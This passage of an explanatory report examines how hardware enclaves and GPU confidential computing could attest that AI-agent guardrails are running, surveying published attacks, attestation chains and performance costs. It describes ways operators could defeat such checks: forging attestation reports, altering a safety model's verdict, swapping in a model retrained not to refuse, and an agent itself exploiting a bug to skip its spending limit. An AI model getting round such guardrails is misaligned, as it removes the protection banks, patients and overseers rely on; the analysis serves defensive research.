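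Cheap attacks may matter even if no state ever uses one. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive". A cloud company can refuse an order more convincingly if it has no practical way to obey. That argument is weaker now that the parts for an attack cost $159 and the designs are public, although a company that complied would still risk its customers' trust.

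### When the agent's operator owns the server

None of these safeguards apply to a developer that runs agents on its own machines. The bank or customer would not notice the slow memory that made TEE.fail conspicuous, because they see only the signed report.

Excluding physical attacks therefore excludes the party that the guardrail is meant to restrain. A hospital can hire a data centre to supply the physical security that Intel and AMD leave out, but a bank that receives a report from an agent's owner may not know where the machine is. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told a reporter in an article carried by Wombatech.

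Blockchain projects have already run into this problem, because many let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also obtained the master key of SECRET, the network that van Schaik and colleagues had broken through ÆPIC Leak. They took a key directly from the network's own enclave and did not need the attestation key, so better protection for attestation keys alone would not have stopped them.

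The same route would expose the signing key in the payment example, while the genuine guardrail kept producing genuine reports. TEE.fail and DDRop forged reports only for Intel's designs, but TEE.fail also recovered signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine, so a verifier can take less reassurance from the use of AMD hardware.

A report from a privately owned server is weak evidence if the operator has a competent engineer and a reason to cheat, but it still has some value. Without an enclave, a developer can switch off a guardrail by editing a configuration file and later call it a mistake. Extracting a key and forging reports takes planning and can't be passed off as an accident, so a developer with a business to lose may well decide against it. The report is less convincing when the potential gain is large or the developer is anonymous.

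### Possible remedies

Bringing back the version tree would restore freshness, but it would take up memory. Early SGX reserved 128 MB to provide 93.5 MB of usable memory, and much of the difference held version numbers and check values. At the same ratio, a server with 1 TB would lose about 270 GB, though a newer design could probably manage with less. Checking versions also slows down memory access, and a larger memory needs a larger tree. Chuang and colleagues regard strong encryption at this scale as a problem for further research.

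A simple guardrail, such as a program that checks spending limits, would fit easily into 93.5 MB, though the agent and its model would not. A manufacturer could in principle offer a small, strongly protected area for guardrails and signing keys alongside the larger, weaker one. Such an area would still reveal its memory addresses, as Membuster showed, so the signing code would have to access memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the key.

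TDX already has an optional mode with stronger integrity protection, which stores a 28-bit check value with the data. This mode helps customers who share a server with an attacker. Under the default mode, the DDRop team could read another customer's memory and switch that customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the stronger mode would prevent tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own. The stronger mode therefore does little for a bank, because a dishonest developer wants to forge the measurement of its own virtual machine.

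Programmers can make deterministic encryption less revealing by adding a changing counter to each piece of data before the processor encrypts it. According to a news report quoted beneath Schneier's post, the researchers suggest a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data, so counters would take up half the memory. That may be acceptable for the few routines that handle keys. The counters would prevent an observer from matching ciphertexts, but they don't by themselves stop the processor from accepting an old copy of the encrypted data.

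Firmware can fix some physical attacks. KU Leuven reports that software updates from Intel and AMD dealt with BadRAM. In December 2025 AMD released firmware for another flaw, which could have let somebody with physical access run code on the security co-processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this fix as an extra precaution, since the attack fell outside the threat model. But Intel has indicated that microcode can't update the memory encryption engine, so the encryption weakness that some interposers exploit will last as long as the processors do. A verifier can't protect itself from these interposers by requiring newer firmware, as it can with most software attacks.

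Running the same task with several independent operators can help protect integrity. According to the Ritual engineer's post, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy, whereas confidential data becomes less safe with every operator that holds a copy. This approach would suit a fixed spending rule, which should give the same answer everywhere. It would work less well for an agent whose language model may give different outputs for the same input.

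Otherwise, the remedy is to keep attackers away from the machine. Sealed enclosures could do this for individual machines, but ordinary servers don't have them. Chuang and colleagues recommend that verifiers accept only processors in known, secure locations, and several blockchain projects are introducing location checks. A developer with servers in its own office would fail these checks and have to move its agents to a data centre that the verifier trusts.

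## Flaws in the protected software itself: TrustZone on phones and devices

An agent on a phone, in a car or in a robot can't be moved to a guarded data centre, because the device's owner already holds it. Phones and many other small devices use Arm's TrustZone as their enclave technology. Attackers have seldom needed an interposer to defeat it, because most of the known flaws are ordinary programming mistakes in the software that TrustZone protects.

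### One processor, two worlds

TrustZone has two worlds, a normal one that runs Android and its apps, and a secure one. The hardware tracks which world is active and keeps the normal world out of the secure world's memory. *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the software on the secure side. A small operating system supports secure applications, each with its own job, such as storing keys, checking fingerprints or decrypting films. Beneath them, a program called the secure monitor switches between the worlds and has the highest privileges on the device.

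TrustZone's secure world accepts only code signed by the phone's makers, whereas SGX and confidential virtual machines run code that the customer chose. The developer of an agent would therefore need a maker's agreement to put a guardrail in the secure world. The guardrail would then share an operating system with the other secure applications. According to *ReZone* (2022), that operating system has unrestricted access to the memory of both the secure and normal worlds. An attacker who gets into it through a flaw in the film-decryption application can also reach the keys for mobile banking.

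### What researchers have found

Cerdeira and colleagues collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018 on secure-world software, mainly from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. Of these, 124 had entries in the public CVE database of vulnerabilities. Fifty-three of those entries were critical, which normally means an attacker could completely compromise the secure world, Android or both. Qualcomm accounted for 74% of the entries, though the team warns that this may only reflect more diligent reporting.

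Linux had 1,647 entries over the same period, but only 15% were critical, compared with 43% for the secure-world systems. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since a flaw in highly privileged code does more damage. But the secure-world systems also lacked defences that ordinary operating systems had. For example, none of the five properly randomised where programs sit in memory, a standard way to make flaws harder to exploit.

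The team classified 187 reports of programming errors. About 65% were failures to check input or output, such as accepting more data than a buffer can hold. Roughly half of those failures were in the secure applications. Another 27% were mistakes in how the software did its job, such as setting the wrong memory permissions. The rest involved timing conflicts between programs or side channels in software.

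Samsung's key storage had a design flaw that better input checks would not have fixed. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool reverse-engineered it in 26 firmware versions for the Galaxy S8 to S21 (*Trust Dies in Darkness*, 2022). The secure application encrypts each key and gives the result to Android to store. On the S9, Android could choose a value that this type of encryption must never use twice, so an attacker who controlled Android could force a repeat and recover keys. The S10, S20 and S21 had a safer format but still supported the old one, which left them open to the same attack. The flaws affected about 100 million devices. Samsung removed the option to choose the value in August 2021 and the old format that October.

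The Samsung flaws also undermined attestation. Android lets a server check a certificate showing that a key was created in secure hardware. The researchers could obtain a genuine certificate and still extract the key, which they used to bypass a login system that relied on it. A bank that registered a payment agent's signing key this way would have had no sign that someone else had a copy.

### Old versions that phones still accept

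Fixing a flaw in a secure application protects a phone only if the phone refuses to load the flawed version. Android stores most secure applications as ordinary files, and an old file's signature stays valid. To block the old version, the maker has to raise a version number that the phone keeps in protected storage.

Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *Spill the TeA*, extracted 35,541 copies of secure applications from 1,330 firmware images, covering 51 phone models from five makers. They matched 37 known flaws to 2,582 of the copies, but makers had raised the version number to block only 22. On 29 of the 51 models, the newest firmware still accepted at least one vulnerable application. Only Samsung used the version numbers, and the blocks it made came an average of 99 days after it published the flaw.

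Raising the minimum accepted software version on one phone model can endanger other models that still accept the old version. Samsung blocked an old version of a copy-protection application on the Galaxy A10 but not on three other models that used the same code. Anyone comparing the updates could have worked out that the old version had a serious flaw and which phones still accepted it.

Newer phones are better protected. Samsung began raising the numbers regularly with the Galaxy S21 and S22, but told the researchers that it could not make the same change on the older phones they had reported. From the Pixel 6 onwards, Google ships secure applications only as part of the phone's signed firmware, so nobody can load an old one separately. This also means that other companies can't add their own secure applications.

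### Recent findings

*GlobalConfusion* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) describes a weakness in the standard interface for secure applications. A request from Android may contain either a plain number or the address of some data, and the standard relies on each programmer to check which it is. If the programmer forgets, an attacker can pass off a number as an address and often read or change the application's memory. The researchers searched 14,777 secure applications from five vendors and found 14 new critical flaws of this kind and 10 that makers had fixed without announcing them. They proposed making the check compulsory and demonstrated this on OP-TEE, Linaro's open-source secure-world system.

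That default matters more as the standard spreads. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TÄMU*, found that the share of secure applications using the standard rose from 19% in 2015 to more than 55% in 2025. They also built an emulator that runs secure applications on an ordinary computer, which lets testers fuzz them by feeding them large amounts of malformed input. They fuzzed 30 applications and found 17 previously unknown flaws in 11 of them. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that even makers with access to the source code had not been fuzzing it.

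In a December 2025 hacker conference talk, *Not To Be Trusted*, 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp showed how they had taken over a fully updated Xiaomi phone, up to the highest privilege level in the secure world. They got in through an outdated application that the phone still accepted.

Flaws in a phone's start-up code can also undo the protection. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* describes one in phones with MediaTek chips. Somebody holding the phone could connect it by USB before Android started, extract the keys that encrypt its storage and decrypt the contents. Ledger estimated that the flaw might affect 25% of Android phones. Ledger sells dedicated devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, so it has a commercial interest in showing that phones are unsafe.

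Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones* (2026) reports that Trustonic, which makes secure-world software, denied that its product was at fault, saying the same version had no such problem on other companies' chips. An entry in MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* that appears to cover the same flaw lists 35 chipsets and rates the flaw as medium severity. MediaTek said it knew of no attacks using any of the flaws in the bulletin. It had sent phone makers the fix on 5 January, but in March it was still unclear which phones were affected.

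TrustZone has hardware weaknesses too. Two years before Plundervolt, researchers at Columbia University used a phone's power management to cause errors in the secure world. *Devices shown to be vulnerable via remote CLKSCREW attack* (2017) explains that software in the normal world could set the processor's speed and voltage for both worlds. By pushing the speed too high, the team recovered secret keys from a Nexus 6 and loaded their own code into the secure world. They needed control of the phone's software but did not have to open the case. The lead author, Adrian Tang, said a fix might require changes to several layers of the system.

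### How much code a guardrail needs

An enclave doesn't protect a program from its own bugs. If an attacker takes control of the guardrail by exploiting a flaw in it, the attestation report still identifies the program correctly but doesn't show that the attacker controls it.

Larger programs generally contain more such flaws. Cerdeira and colleagues measured several systems, which give a sense of scale.

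| Trusted software | Compiled size | Lines of source code |
|---|---|---|
| Key-storage application (Huawei P8 Lite) | 188 KB | Not public |
| Key-storage application (Google Pixel XL) | 332 KB | Not public |
| seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel | 167 KB | 19,000 |
| OP-TEE, including the secure monitor | 365 KB | 210,000 |
| All of Qualcomm's secure-world software on the Pixel XL | 4.3 MB | Not public |
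| Linux kernel, as found in many confidential virtual machines | 19 MB | 15 million |
| Agent wrapper with guardrail | No published figure | No published figure |

The Linux line count overstates the difference because it includes drivers that a given machine never uses. By compiled size, the Linux kernel is still about 57 times as large as the Pixel's key-storage application, and a confidential virtual machine also contains libraries and applications. The wrapper in *Proof-of-Guardrail*, which includes its own small Linux kernel and libraries, is probably much closer in size to a confidential virtual machine than to a key-storage application.

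This weakens the case for the payment agent's spending limit. The few lines of arithmetic that enforce the limit rely on other code to interpret the agent's request, maintain encrypted connections and manage memory. A flaw in any of that code might let an attacker, or the agent itself, skip the arithmetic or read the signing key.

A guardrail is also easier to reach than a secure application on a phone. An attacker generally needs control of Android, or at least of one of its privileged services, to send requests to a secure application. But a guardrail that reads emails, web pages and tool outputs routinely processes input from strangers, and anyone who knows the agent's address can send it a malformed attachment.

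Old versions of a guardrail are easier to block than old versions of a phone's secure applications. Each phone controls which secure applications it loads, so the maker has to update every phone to block an old version. A bank that checks attestation reports can reject an outdated guardrail everywhere at once by removing its hash from the bank's list. But if several banks accept the same guardrail, they need to remove the hash at the same time. Otherwise the first bank to act reveals to attackers that the old version has a flaw while the other banks still accept it, as happened with Samsung's phones.

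### Devices in their owners' hands

Phone owners usually want the guardrail to work. If malware takes over Android, a spending limit in the secure world still protects the owner's money unless the attacker can exploit another flaw. Without TrustZone, control of Android would be enough to get past the limit, so even an imperfect secure world is useful here.

The owner may object to a rule that serves somebody else, such as a rental company's limits on how a customer uses a car or a robot, and can take as long as they like to attack the device. 0ddc0de and colleagues present their work as a way for owners to regain control, and note that "trusted" here means that the owner can't run code in the secure world. On a phone that accepts old applications, the attacker may not need to find a new vulnerability, because exploits for some of those applications are already public. An attacker at RAND's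 OC2 level, a single capable professional, could probably do this.

Remote attestation is also weaker on these devices. TrustZone doesn't provide it, so device makers have to build it in software. Cerdeira and colleagues note that a verifier must therefore trust all the software in the chain that runs at the highest privilege level. An attacker who gains that level, as the team did on the Xiaomi phone, could in principle make the device report whatever they like.

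Evidence about cars and robots is much thinner, because nearly all of these studies examined phones. Electronic Design's *Security-Oblivious Design Makes TrustZone Vulnerable to Attack* warned after CLKSCREW that a compromise of TrustZone would significantly affect the security of cars. Updates may be a bigger problem for cars than for phones, because cars last far longer than the two and a half to three years that Busch and colleagues give as a smartphone's lifetime. A company that relies on a guardrail in a ten-year-old car would need the manufacturer to have kept updating the car's secure software for all ten years.

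### Arm's successor for virtual machines

Arm introduced the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in 2021. Forough and colleagues describe how it separates four worlds. CCA keeps TrustZone's normal and secure worlds and adds a third for confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, and a fourth for the firmware that keeps the worlds apart. The hypervisor still allocates memory to a realm, but neither it nor the secure world can read that memory. A flaw in the film-decryption application would therefore no longer expose a guardrail running in a realm.

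Arm also designed CCA to support remote attestation, and a developer can run code in a realm without the phone maker's signature. This makes CCA a better fit for guardrails than TrustZone. But a realm normally holds a whole operating system, so the guardrail's developer is responsible for far more code than a typical secure application contains. CCA also needs new processors, which AgenTEE's developers could not yet buy in 2026, and no update can add it to phones and cars already in use.

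### Smaller, safer and verified code

Developers know how to prevent many of these flaws. Busch and colleagues report that all the secure applications on major platforms are written in C or C++, which let a program read or write outside its own data by mistake. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind, and researchers have built a toolkit for writing TrustZone applications in Rust. But rewriting Samsung's key storage in Rust would not have helped, because its flaw was a misuse of encryption rather than a memory error.

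Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code meets a specification. Such a proof guarantees that the seL4 kernel, when correctly configured, keeps programs separate. In 2022, researchers from Columbia University and Arm published a proof for an early version of the firmware that protects CCA's realms. Both proofs cover the layer that isolates programs, not the programs themselves. Omega's security proof covers the messages exchanged in its attestation protocol, so it would not reveal a buffer overflow in the policy engine.

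Keeping the privileged code small is not enough to secure a system. The Xiaomi phone's secure operating system was built on a microkernel, a design that minimizes the most privileged code, but 0ddc0de and colleagues still took it over.

For a guardrail with strict rules, the developer could put only the code that makes the decision in a small enclave. The agent and the code that reads invoices would run outside the enclave and send it a payee and an amount in a fixed format. The enclave would check these against the limits and either sign the payment or refuse it. The code in the enclave could be small enough to write in Rust and perhaps to verify. A flaw in the invoice reader could not expose the signing key or raise the limit, but it could still produce a request for the wrong payment within the limit.

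This division would do little for a guardrail such as Llama Guard 3, which has to read the whole text to judge whether it is safe. Developers could verify the code that runs the model, but they could not prove the model's judgements correct because they have no precise definition of unsafe text.

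## Extending the protection to the GPUs that run the model

A guardrail such as Llama Guard 3 is a language model and normally runs on a GPU, as does the model that drives the agent. A CPU enclave protects only the CPU and its memory. To use an ordinary GPU, the enclave has to send it prompts and weights unencrypted, so the host can read or change them.

If an enclave sends a suspicious email to Llama Guard 3 on an ordinary GPU, the host can change the model's answer from "unsafe" to "safe" before it reaches the enclave. The guardrail's code then runs exactly as measured but lets the email through. The host could also replace the agent's own model with a cheaper one, or one retrained not to refuse requests, without changing the processor's report. A fixed spending limit would still hold, because the processor checks it without the GPU.

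A verifier learns even less when the model sits behind an outside service. *AEX* (2026) proposes that such services sign a record linking each request to its response. The signature would expose tampering in transit, but it would not prove which weights produced the response, what hardware ran them, or whether the service added a hidden prompt.

### How Nvidia protects a GPU

Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU sold with confidential computing built in. It works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Nvidia publishes few technical details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages. The protection starts up in four steps.

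1. Identify. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. The GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce its attestation key.
2. Lock. The GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall stops the host from reaching it.
3. Connect. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic.
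4. Report. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records. A verifier in the virtual machine checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

The GPU still can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts data and leaves it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside the protected region. This encryption is stronger than the kind that protects the processor's own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that it mixes a new value into every message, so repeated messages look different and the receiver rejects old copies. Someone who put an interposer on this link would not see the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail exploited.

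The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). That memory sits in the same package as the GPU, with no exposed wires where an attacker could attach an interposer. The attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues think would probably destroy the chip.

### Two reports for one computation

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration but doesn't identify the model or the guardrail. The verifier has to identify those from the processor's report and check that the two reports belong together. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, has the virtual machine treat the GPU as untrusted until the GPU proves its configuration. *C8s* (2026) puts the GPU's evidence into the machine's combined report, so one service can check everything.

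Both approaches depend on an uncompromised processor. TEE.fail combined a forged processor report with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. The GPU's report also doesn't reveal the machine's physical location.

Nvidia's stated goals include stopping interposers on the processor's memory bus from leaking data. The GPU can't prevent such leaks, because Intel and AMD supply the memory encryption and exclude these attacks from their guarantees. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the protection of the GPU, which the virtual machine configures and supplies with sensitive data. The attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX therefore also undermine the protection of any GPU used with those systems.

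### What outsiders found in a closed design

Gu and colleagues traced six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and an H100, and found gaps mostly in the protection of the information that accompanies the data. For example, the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's management processor but leaves their queue positions and sequence numbers readable. A host could use these to follow the driver's activity, and might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions. Large memory transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal their size. The signals that confirm the GPU has wiped its memory were also unprotected.

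The team disclosed all of these gaps to Nvidia and did not report recovering any weights or prompts through them. The sixth route matters most for an agent because it carries the weights and prompts, but outsiders know the least about it. It runs through CUDA, the Nvidia software that programs use to load data and start calculations. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, so the researchers could only speculate about how Nvidia protects the route.

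They also scanned the roughly four million register positions that a host can try to read. With protection switched on, 1,042 still returned data. Nvidia has not documented what most of the GPU's registers do, so the lack of a published break as serious as Fabricked is weak evidence that the H100 is secure, as it is with Intel's undocumented internal network.

### Links between GPUs and trusted I/O

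Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper systems, eight GPUs can join one confidential virtual machine, but Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise this traffic, but says the equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain. Equipment for reading the memory bus was also expensive in 2019.

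Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Gu and colleagues tested neither. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only encrypted links.

Trusted I/O standards would replace the bounce buffer. TDISP governs how a virtual machine checks and admits a device, and IDE encrypts the connection between them in hardware. Once admitted, the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so programmers no longer risk making mistakes when deciding which data to encrypt for transfer. But the GPU also joins the virtual machine's trusted computing base, so a flaw in its firmware could expose private memory that programmers never meant to send.

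The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the standards. Linux gained initial support only in February 2026, and a Blackwell system that two engineers benchmarked in June 2026 still used bounce buffers.

### Native support or a bridge

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, compares two ways to bring an AI accelerator, such as a GPU, inside the protected boundary. The goal is to keep weights and prompts secret, assuming that the model's owner, its users and the cloud provider don't trust one another.

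In the first design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can decrypt the data that the host's processor passes to it. A guardrail that runs on the processor has to read the text, so an agent would normally need the other version, used by the H100, which has one enclave on the processor and another on the accelerator.

The second design is for accelerators without such features. The provider attaches the accelerator to a processor enclave, either by using hardware controls that let only the enclave reach it or by treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

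| | Native support | Bridge from a processor enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Data on its way to the accelerator | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| What keeps the host out | The accelerator's hardware | Controls in the processor or hypervisor |
| Debugging features | The accelerator disables them | The enclave's developer or the provider must see to it |
| Evidence about the accelerator | Its own signed report | None from the accelerator |
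| Links between accelerators | Outside the paper's scope | Outside the paper's scope |

Both designs rely on the provider to guarantee that nobody has stolen the attestation keys and that the hardware measures code correctly. The provider can also promise to restrict its own staff, though outsiders would find this hard to check. With a bridge, a verifier must also trust the provider to have set up the connection correctly. This may be enough for a company protecting its weights in a cloud it already trusts, but it is much weaker evidence about a developer that owns the server.

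Weak key management can defeat either design. The weights stay encrypted until a key service checks the enclave's report and releases the key. If that service runs in an ordinary cloud account, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can change the policy for releasing the key and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The owner must also revoke old enclave programs' access to the key. Otherwise, an attacker can load one with a known flaw and request the key, much as attackers load outdated secure applications on phones.

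### One agent, part by part

In an example that shows where the protection ends, the hospital agent that answers patients' emails runs in a confidential virtual machine with one H100 GPU. A fixed rule lets it write only to the address on a patient's file, and Llama Guard 3 checks each reply on the same GPU. The agent reads a patient database, looks up medicines on the web and sends its replies through an outside mail service.

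| Part | Where it is | What a verifier can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address rule | Virtual machine | Hash of the code | Whether it has bugs |
| Weights of both models | GPU's protected memory | Hash taken while loading | How the models behave |
| System prompt | Virtual machine, then GPU | Hash of the text | Whether the model obeys it |
| Patients' emails | Virtual machine, then GPU | A hash of each, with no expected value to compare | Whether one contains planted instructions |
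| Notes from earlier conversations | Encrypted on the host's disk | Hash of the stored copy | Whether the host has restored an old copy |
| Key for the mail service | Virtual machine | Its public half | Whether other keys open the same mailbox |
| GPU firmware | GPU | Nvidia's signed measurements | Undiscovered flaws |
| Patient database | Hospital's server | Nothing, unless it has its own enclave | Whether the records are correct |
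| Medicine website and mail service | Elsewhere | Nothing | What they return, and what they do with the data they receive |

This division broadly follows a diagram by Forough and colleagues, in which the model, credentials and tool checks are inside the boundary, while storage and outside tools are either outside it or only partly covered. The encrypted connection to the medicine website stops the host from altering the page, but the page may already contain errors or hostile content. Data can also leave by permitted routes. If the agent types a patient's name and diagnosis into the website's search box, the hardware will let both through. Neither the address rule nor the check on replies covers searches, so the hospital would need another rule for them.

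If the hospital instead used a commercial model through an outside service, the weights would be outside the boundary and the service would receive the emails. The address rule would still stop the agent from writing to strangers.

### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, which had no GPU, cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary GPU. Protected GPUs come much closer to normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that protection reduced an H100's throughput by 4% to 8%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the newer H200, the penalty shrinks as the GPU processes more requests at once and longer inputs.

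*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published high ones. On well-configured systems, a large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software, a smaller model on one GPU lost 34% to 39%.

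The smaller model lost so much because, with protection on, the standard software made the GPU wait until each result had reached the processor before starting the next step. Without protection, the GPU starts its next step while the processor is still collecting the last result. Patches that restored this overlap removed almost all of the penalty in a test on another model.

Protection also adds about 12 microseconds to each job the processor submits to the GPU. In a test with different software, a step of text generation involved about 185 jobs, and these delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. In a simulation, recording all the jobs in a step and submitting them as one reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04.

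The penalty may be larger for agents than for chatbots, because agents often read long documents and then produce a short tool call. In tests with short outputs and some optimisations turned off, one model's penalty rose from 9% to 14.5% as its inputs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its GPUs had to exchange encrypted data while processing the input. For another model, which was divided among the GPUs so that they exchanged less data, the penalty fell from 11% to 2% over the same range. Most businesses could accept even the higher penalties, though the measurements exclude attestation and start-up time.

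### What a model's hash tells a verifier

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general enclave program that can load many models, so its measurement doesn't show which model it loaded. *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses this by having the measured server hash the weights and include the hash in its attestation evidence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also links that hash to the system prompt, the input and each output.

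The hash is good evidence of which model is running, because quietly switching to a cheaper or retrained model changes it. But changing one number among billions also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has changed. A match is informative about behaviour only if somebody has already tested the model with that hash, because nobody can predict a large model's behaviour by reading its weights.

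*Attestable Audit* supplies the missing test much as Schnabl and colleagues did, by linking the hash to a benchmark score, such as one for resistance to prompt injection. But a model that resisted 98% of a benchmark's attacks could still fail against a real attacker, who can keep trying.

The hash also has to cover everything that shapes the model's answers. Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and a hash of the original model would not cover the adapter. *Trusted Model Environment* includes the adapter in its hash, but computes the hash only once, at start-up. A host that later gained debug access, as in the Mior attack, could therefore alter the weights while the virtual machine prepared them for the GPU, and the recorded hash would stay the same.

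## Who vouches for an attestation report

A hash is only as trustworthy as the signature on the report that contains it. When the bank in the payment example accepts a report, it relies on several companies it may never have dealt with, and some of them could produce a false report that the bank could not detect.

### From the bank back to the factory

Suppose the payment agent runs on a server with Intel TDX. Intel's signing enclave on that server signs the report with its attestation key. A second key, the Provisioning Certification Key, certifies the first, and Intel certifies the second. The chain of certificates ends at Intel's root certificate, which the bank has to trust.

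Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* explains that remote attestation depends on a secret root provisioning key inside every processor with SGX. For servers with several processors, Intel also runs a registration service that verifies the hardware is genuine and lets the server attest as a single machine.

AMD certifies the key that signs the report, and its firmware derives that key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an alternative in which a cloud provider's machines can sign with a key derived from a seed that AMD manages for that provider. Reports from those machines show which cloud they came from. Nvidia's GPUs have a separate chain of trust that starts from the secret burned into each GPU, and AWS signs Nitro reports under its own root certificate.

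Sakurai points out that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. The manufacturer could therefore imitate a server without breaking into it.

| Link | Who controls it | What a failure would allow | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | The server's processor | False reports in that machine's name | Somebody publishes the key, or one machine appears in too many places |
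| Device certificate and root key | Manufacturer | Certificates for chips that don't exist | The manufacturer checks its production records |
| Firmware signing key | Manufacturer | Firmware that signs false measurements | Researchers take the firmware apart |
| Status and revocation lists | Manufacturer | Vulnerable machines pass as sound | Outsiders compare the lists with published flaws |
| Cloud provider | Provider | False reports on Nitro; elsewhere, attacks on the host or a dishonest verification service | An independent verifier disagrees; on Nitro, probably nobody outside AWS |
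| Published source code | Guardrail's developer | A harmful program with a valid expected hash | Somebody rebuilds the program and reads the code |

Most documented failures involve a single chip. Foreshadow and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, and in 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted an Intel chip's root provisioning key. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 Ermolov also extracted a wrapping key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-power consumer processors. No update can replace that key, because it is in the hardware. A bank can avoid the problem by accepting only current server chips.

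Nobody has publicly documented the theft of Intel's or AMD's root signing key. Firmware signing has a worse record, because Google's researchers could load their own AMD microcode without having AMD's key. Attestation also depends on how the machine is set up. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* presents a mathematical model of TDX that includes its initialization phase. In this model, integrity, freshness and secrecy fail for the trusted computing base that Intel claims. Earlier work missed this because it modelled only the attestation protocol.

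### Status lists and old machines

Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes a service that lets verifiers download device certificates, revocation lists and information about the trusted computing base. The verifier compares the versions in a report with Intel's information and gets a status, such as up to date or out of date. AMD includes the versions in its reports and leaves the verifier to set a minimum. Nvidia publishes the measurements it expects from its GPU firmware and answers queries about revoked certificates.

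After Intel fixes a flaw, a server needs the new microcode and a new certificate, and Intel has to change the status of servers that lack them. On AMD machines, a new firmware version automatically produces a new signing key, but the old key's certificate remains valid.

Intel's status can lag behind the facts, as it did after ÆPIC Leak. Intel has a reason to delay, because marking machines as out of date can cut off paying customers. A bank that automatically follows Intel's status lets Intel decide how long vulnerable machines count as sound. The bank could set a stricter rule, but it would then have to read every security bulletin and deal with the complaints.

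### When a stolen key looks honest

Intel's response to TEE.fail shows revocation at its best. The researchers had built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025 Intel added the key to its revocation lists and told verifiers to download a fresh copy. The sample verification tool that came with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the fake reports. Any company that saves the lists to avoid repeated downloads will likewise accept reports made with a newly revoked key until it updates its copy.

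Intel could revoke that key because the researchers had made their forgeries public. A thief who kept quiet would be much harder to catch, since a forged report has the same valid signature and processor identifier as a genuine one. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to report it, but a bank that sees only valid reports has little reason to suspect misuse.

Verifiers can use the processor identifier to look for signs of a copied key, such as one server that appears to run agents for 40 unrelated companies, or more agents than its hardware could handle. Intel can then revoke that server alone, which was not possible with the anonymous reports used at the time of Foreshadow. But a developer that forges reports for a single agent under a single server's identifier would create no such pattern.

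An attacker can produce a false report without a stolen key, as the Mior attack showed. If AMD knew that a chip had been abused this way, it could revoke the chip's certificate, but the report itself would not reveal the abuse.

### A matching hash and reviewed code

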